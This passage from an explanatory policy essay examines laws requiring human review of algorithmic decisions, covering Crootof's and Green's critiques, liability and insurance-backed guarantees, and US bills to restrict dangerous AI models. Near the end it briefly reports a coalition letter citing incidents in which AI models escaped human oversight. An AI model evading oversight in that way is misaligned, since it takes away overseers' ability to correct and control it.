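- "warm body": keeping a human job
- interface: helping people use the system

A reviewer who can't tell a right output from a wrong one is little use for correcting errors, but may still fill several of the other roles. A benefits officer who can't judge a fraud score can still tell a claimant which records the score was based on and pass on the claimant's objection. A law requiring a person to approve every trade would slow down high-frequency trading even if that person knew nothing about share prices.

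Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the human reviewer's role, because different roles need different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who justifies the result needs to understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. One who is there to take the blame needs neither. Stating the role would also expose weak reasons for review, such as protecting jobs while claiming to catch errors. If errors were the only concern, the law could require better software instead.

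They also warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice a weakness in an algorithm, add a person with the matching strength, and assume the pair will have the strengths of both. But the pair can still make many mistakes, as happened at Michigan's unemployment agency. An audit found that 93% of the fraud accusations its MIDAS system made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The state later agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding, but a system with that error rate even after human review isn't fit to use.

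### Reasons that people can contest

People who have lost a job or a benefit can only argue against the reason for the decision if they know it. A human reviewer can give the reason, listen to the reply and change the result. This argument for review holds even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the system, because the person affected may bring facts the system lacked. In Colorado's example, the missing fact is that an investigation had cleared a tenant of rental violations.

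The argument mainly supports a duty to give reasons and a right to a hearing. Neither requires a person to review every output beforehand, and American lenders already have to give reasons for automated refusals. Having a reviewer also doesn't guarantee a true explanation. Crootof and colleagues point out that if the reviewer doesn't know how the system reached its result, the explanation is little more than an after-the-fact rationalisation.

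Hearings also come late. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) objects that a right to review on request puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* adds that EU law gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of such reviews. A law could reduce the burden by making firms and agencies look for other people affected by the same mistake. If one claimant proves that a system misread a type of payslip, the agency can search for every other refusal based on that type of payslip.

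### Decisions that should belong to people

Some people believe that a machine shouldn't decide certain matters, however accurate it is. Crootof and colleagues describe a strong and a weak version of this view. In the strong version, an automated decision reduces a person to their data, and a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. In the weak version, the human decision-maker matters because they can listen, consider context and give reasons.

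Criminal sentencing is the most persuasive example. Crootof and colleagues think the value of human reasons and respect might justify keeping the judge central even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. Letting software decide to shoot down an incoming missile doesn't raise the same concern, because the target isn't a person who could be wronged.

If the strong version is right, it supports banning the automated decision more than requiring human review. A defendant whose judge always adopts the score gains little respect from the judge's signature. France's ban on automated court decisions fits the argument better. But a less accurate judge will imprison some people whom the algorithm would have released, and they have a claim to respect too, which is a reason to keep the list of decisions reserved for humans short. Unlike a verification requirement, such a ban would remain even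 if researchers learned to check every output.

### Systems that nobody can verify yet

A more cautious argument is that AI systems should not be deployed until people can verify their output. A fault in one system can affect every case at once, possibly without anyone noticing, whereas a careless clerk affects only their own cases. A duty to verify would also give developers a reason to invest in better checking.

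Delaying a system that is more accurate than the people it would replace leads to more wrong decisions. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Its staff get 6% of them wrong and a new system would get 4% wrong, so a year's delay causes 2,000 extra wrong decisions. But suppose the system might have a hidden fault that would make 40% of its decisions wrong for a year before anyone noticed. Waiting would then prevent errors on average only if the chance of such a fault was above about 5.6%. If monitoring would reveal the fault after a month and the staff then took over again, the chance would have to be above about 41%.

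The argument for waiting is strongest when nobody can observe the system's failures or undo the harm, and much weaker when an agency can detect a fault quickly and reverse its decisions. A rule requiring someone to verify every output would delay the system in both situations.

KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues* argues instead that the law shouldn't require a person in the loop where that lowers accuracy. It suggests that if software could land an aircraft using a hundred variables no pilot could combine, the safest course might be to switch off the pilots' controls. A long enough record could show whether this is true for ordinary landings, but it would provide less evidence about rare emergencies. Since a crash can't be reversed, keeping a pilot may add valuable resilience even if the pilot makes the average landing slightly worse.

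### How review can protect a bad system

Green makes the fullest case against relying on human review. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. He classifies 20 as restricting "solely" automated decisions, 14 as emphasising human discretion, and seven as calling for meaningful human input. He finds two flaws in these policies.

The first is that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake with risk scores, often detaining defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. More training or more freedom to override wouldn't obviously solve both problems. Later experiments on reviewers mostly support Green, although the knee scan study shows that a well-designed review can work.

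The second flaw is that the promise of review makes bad systems easier to adopt. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when critics objected. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

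Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin sentencing case. The court allowed judges to use a risk score partly because the sentence would have been the same without it. But there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Similarly, he argues that if officials trust an algorithm only because staff will often overrule it, they should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

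This is a strong argument against untested human review, but other safeguards can also give false assurance. An accuracy certificate might make facial recognition easier to defend even if the real objection is to police tracking people in public. Green recognises that neither better accuracy nor perfect reviewers would answer that objection, so he wants some uses banned outright.

### Green's test before adoption

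Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first rule out uses that violate fundamental rights. It would then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
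| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps if research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency must test the combination. Green suggests cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the staff who would do the job. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the tests suggested that decisions would improve and that staff could oversee it as intended. It would then keep monitoring both. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

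Many current policies let an agency use an algorithm as long as somebody reviews its decisions. Green would require the agency to show first that the review works. That rule is better, but it would be demanding. An algorithm would count as trustworthy only if its source code, training data and development were transparent, which would exclude many commercial models even if they performed well. Private employers also have no obvious equivalent of the public vote, though a regulator could require the same experiments.

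Green's assumption that algorithms follow predetermined rules and can't adapt to unusual cases is out of date. A current language model can read a claimant's letter about a rare illness and take it into account. Green uses the assumption to argue that decisions needing discretion should stay mostly with people. The case for that now depends more on who ought to decide than on what software can do.

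### What could replace the check

Crootof and colleagues suggest that other rules may sometimes serve a reviewer's purpose better. For example, performance standards and audits might better promote accuracy, and disclosure requirements might better provide reasons for a decision. The main replacements differ in who must act and what must be measurable.

| Replacement | Who bears the burden | What must be measurable | How a firm could evade it |
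|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of performance before use | Developer or deployer | Error rate on realistic cases with known answers | Test on easy cases, or change the system after the test |
| Monitoring of outcomes | Deployer, with a regulator checking its reports | What happened after each decision, including refusals | Stop collecting bad news, or choose a flattering measure |
| Strict liability or insurance | Whoever the law makes liable, once the injured person proves harm and its cause | The harm, and its link to the system | Hold too little money to pay, or shift the cost by contract |
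| Review of a random sample | Deployer | The right answer in each sampled case | Prepare the sampled files specially, or use a lenient reviewer |
| Review of contested cases | The affected person at first, then the deployer | Whether the facts or reasons were wrong | Make complaints difficult, or settle them without fixing the cause |

Monitoring and proof before use work best together. A test can keep a bad system from harming anyone, but it becomes out of date when the developer changes the model. Monitoring can catch the change, but only after some people have been harmed. The medical trials and bank backtests described earlier show that both methods are practical where the truth becomes known, but neither can establish whether an employer was right to reject an applicant.

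Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm without proof that it was careless, so a regulator doesn't have to decide which safeguards the firm should use. The firm's incentive to prevent harm depends on victims claiming compensation. If each wrong decision costs someone $10,000 but only one victim in 50 recovers the money, the firm pays an average of $200 per wrong decision. It would then have no financial reason to spend $300 preventing each one.

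*Humans Outside the Loop* argues that under current law, contracts limiting liability and the distance between an AI developer and the eventual injury make it harder for victims to recover anything. It proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it who build the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise argues that the law should distinguish between types of human involvement and stop blaming people who couldn't have prevented a failure.

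The EU is making some claims easier to prove. Member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. According to Bauer, courts may presume a defect or its cause when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The AI Act will also require firms to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. But the logs may no longer exist if someone discovers two years later that they lost a job because of a faulty score.

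### Paying to prove that reviewers are real

Bauer suggests a way for a firm to prove that its reviewers catch errors, even though clients can't observe this directly. The firm promises a large payment whenever the AI makes a mistake, the reviewers miss it and the client can prove it. Such a promise is cheaper for a firm with capable reviewers.

Suppose an AI system fails in 2% of jobs, clients can prove half of the failures that reviewers miss, and the promised payment is €100,000 for each proven failure. A firm whose reviewers catch 80% of failures expects to pay 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 × €100,000, or €200 per job. A firm whose reviewers catch only 20% expects to pay €800. If clients will pay €500 extra for a job with this guarantee, only the firm with capable reviewers profits from offering it.

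The idea has several limits. A promise is worth only what the client can collect, and insurance can remove the difference between the two firms. If an insurer charges both the same premium without inspecting them, the guarantee no longer costs the weaker firm more. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, calculates how much financial backing can help clients distinguish the firms. The maximum is:

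W + (1 + λ)qK

Here W is the firm's own capital, K is the amount the insurer can cover, λ is the insurer's mark-up, and q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how good the reviewers are. With €1 million of its own capital, €9 million of cover and no mark-up, a firm has €10 million of useful backing if the audit always reveals how good the reviewers are, but only €1 million if the insurer does not audit. Without audits, more cover does not increase the useful backing. If clients can see the audit's findings, though, they may not need the guarantee.

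Courts might also refuse to enforce the promise. If a client can prove only half of the missed failures, the payment for each proven failure must be twice the loss to compensate the client fully on average. English courts can enforce a sum larger than the loss if it protects a legitimate interest. Bauer knows of no case that has recognised preserving human skill as such an interest, and considers American law less open to the idea.

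The guarantee also becomes less informative as AI improves. If the system in the example failed in only 0.1% of jobs, the two firms would expect to pay €10 and €40. The gap would shrink from €600 to €30, and keeping it at €600 would require raising the promised payment to €2 million. Bauer (2026) finds in *The Institutional Window* that the share of work people must do to stay skilled rises as AI failures become rarer. The law can help clients see that skill, but the firm still has to pay for the practice that maintains it.

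These results come from mathematical models, not from a trial of whether guarantees make firms keep better reviewers. Bauer also discloses a business interest as founder and managing director of a compliance advisory firm, and as author and publisher of a practitioner's book based on this work. That doesn't invalidate the mathematics, but it is a reason to want independent evidence before writing the idea into law. Even if guarantees work, they would be better suited to clients who buy an audit or a translation than to job applicants, who don't choose the screening tool and can rarely prove it was wrong.

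### Bills that would restrict dangerous models

A review requirement might limit AI by accident if no reviewer can meet it, whereas several proposals in Congress would deliberately limit the most capable models. Three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Developers would have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. The government could impose civil penalties and use an emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

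Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Schiff's earlier *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called for a law requiring independent monitors inside all AI companies.

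The FRONTIER Act relies more on outside evaluation. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, one supporter praised its use of competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Transformer reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three proposals was law in early December.

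Direct limits also have a measurement problem, because someone has to recognise which models are dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) warned that a check before release would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models. If the centre could properly examine four models a year and companies released 12, it would have to delay most of them or let some through with little scrutiny. An emergency power also depends on the government learning of the danger in time.

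### Which is the better brake?

Direct limits restrain dangerous capabilities better than review laws do, because they apply to the source of the danger. Suppose one model ranks job applicants and another can break into the control systems of power stations. A strict review law might stop an employer from using the first, but it wouldn't restrict the second, which can do damage without making a decision about an applicant, borrower or patient.

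The timing also differs, because review laws mostly apply when an organisation uses an output to decide something about a person. They don't stop a company from training a more capable model, or from using it internally to write code and conduct research. The laws would apply if the company used the model to rate its own employees, but not if it used the model to design the next model. In September, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked senators for independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment. It cited incidents in which models escaped human oversight, which can happen before a company sells the model.

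Laws that require human review could slow AI development by reducing what companies earn from their models. But customers would still buy those models for programming, research and other work that the laws don't cover. Developers could also make a system's hiring decisions easier to check while its abilities in other fields kept growing. How much the laws slowed development would depend on which markets required human review, not on how dangerous the models were.

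Direct limits on models wouldn't replace review laws either. A model can pass every test for catastrophic risk and still deny someone a benefit because of a wrong address. The two kinds of law can also conflict. A September Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, the draft could have taken away people's right to a human review in Colorado. The SAFE AI outline would let states keep stronger protections, so Congress could restrict dangerous models without taking away a rejected tenant's chance to correct the record.
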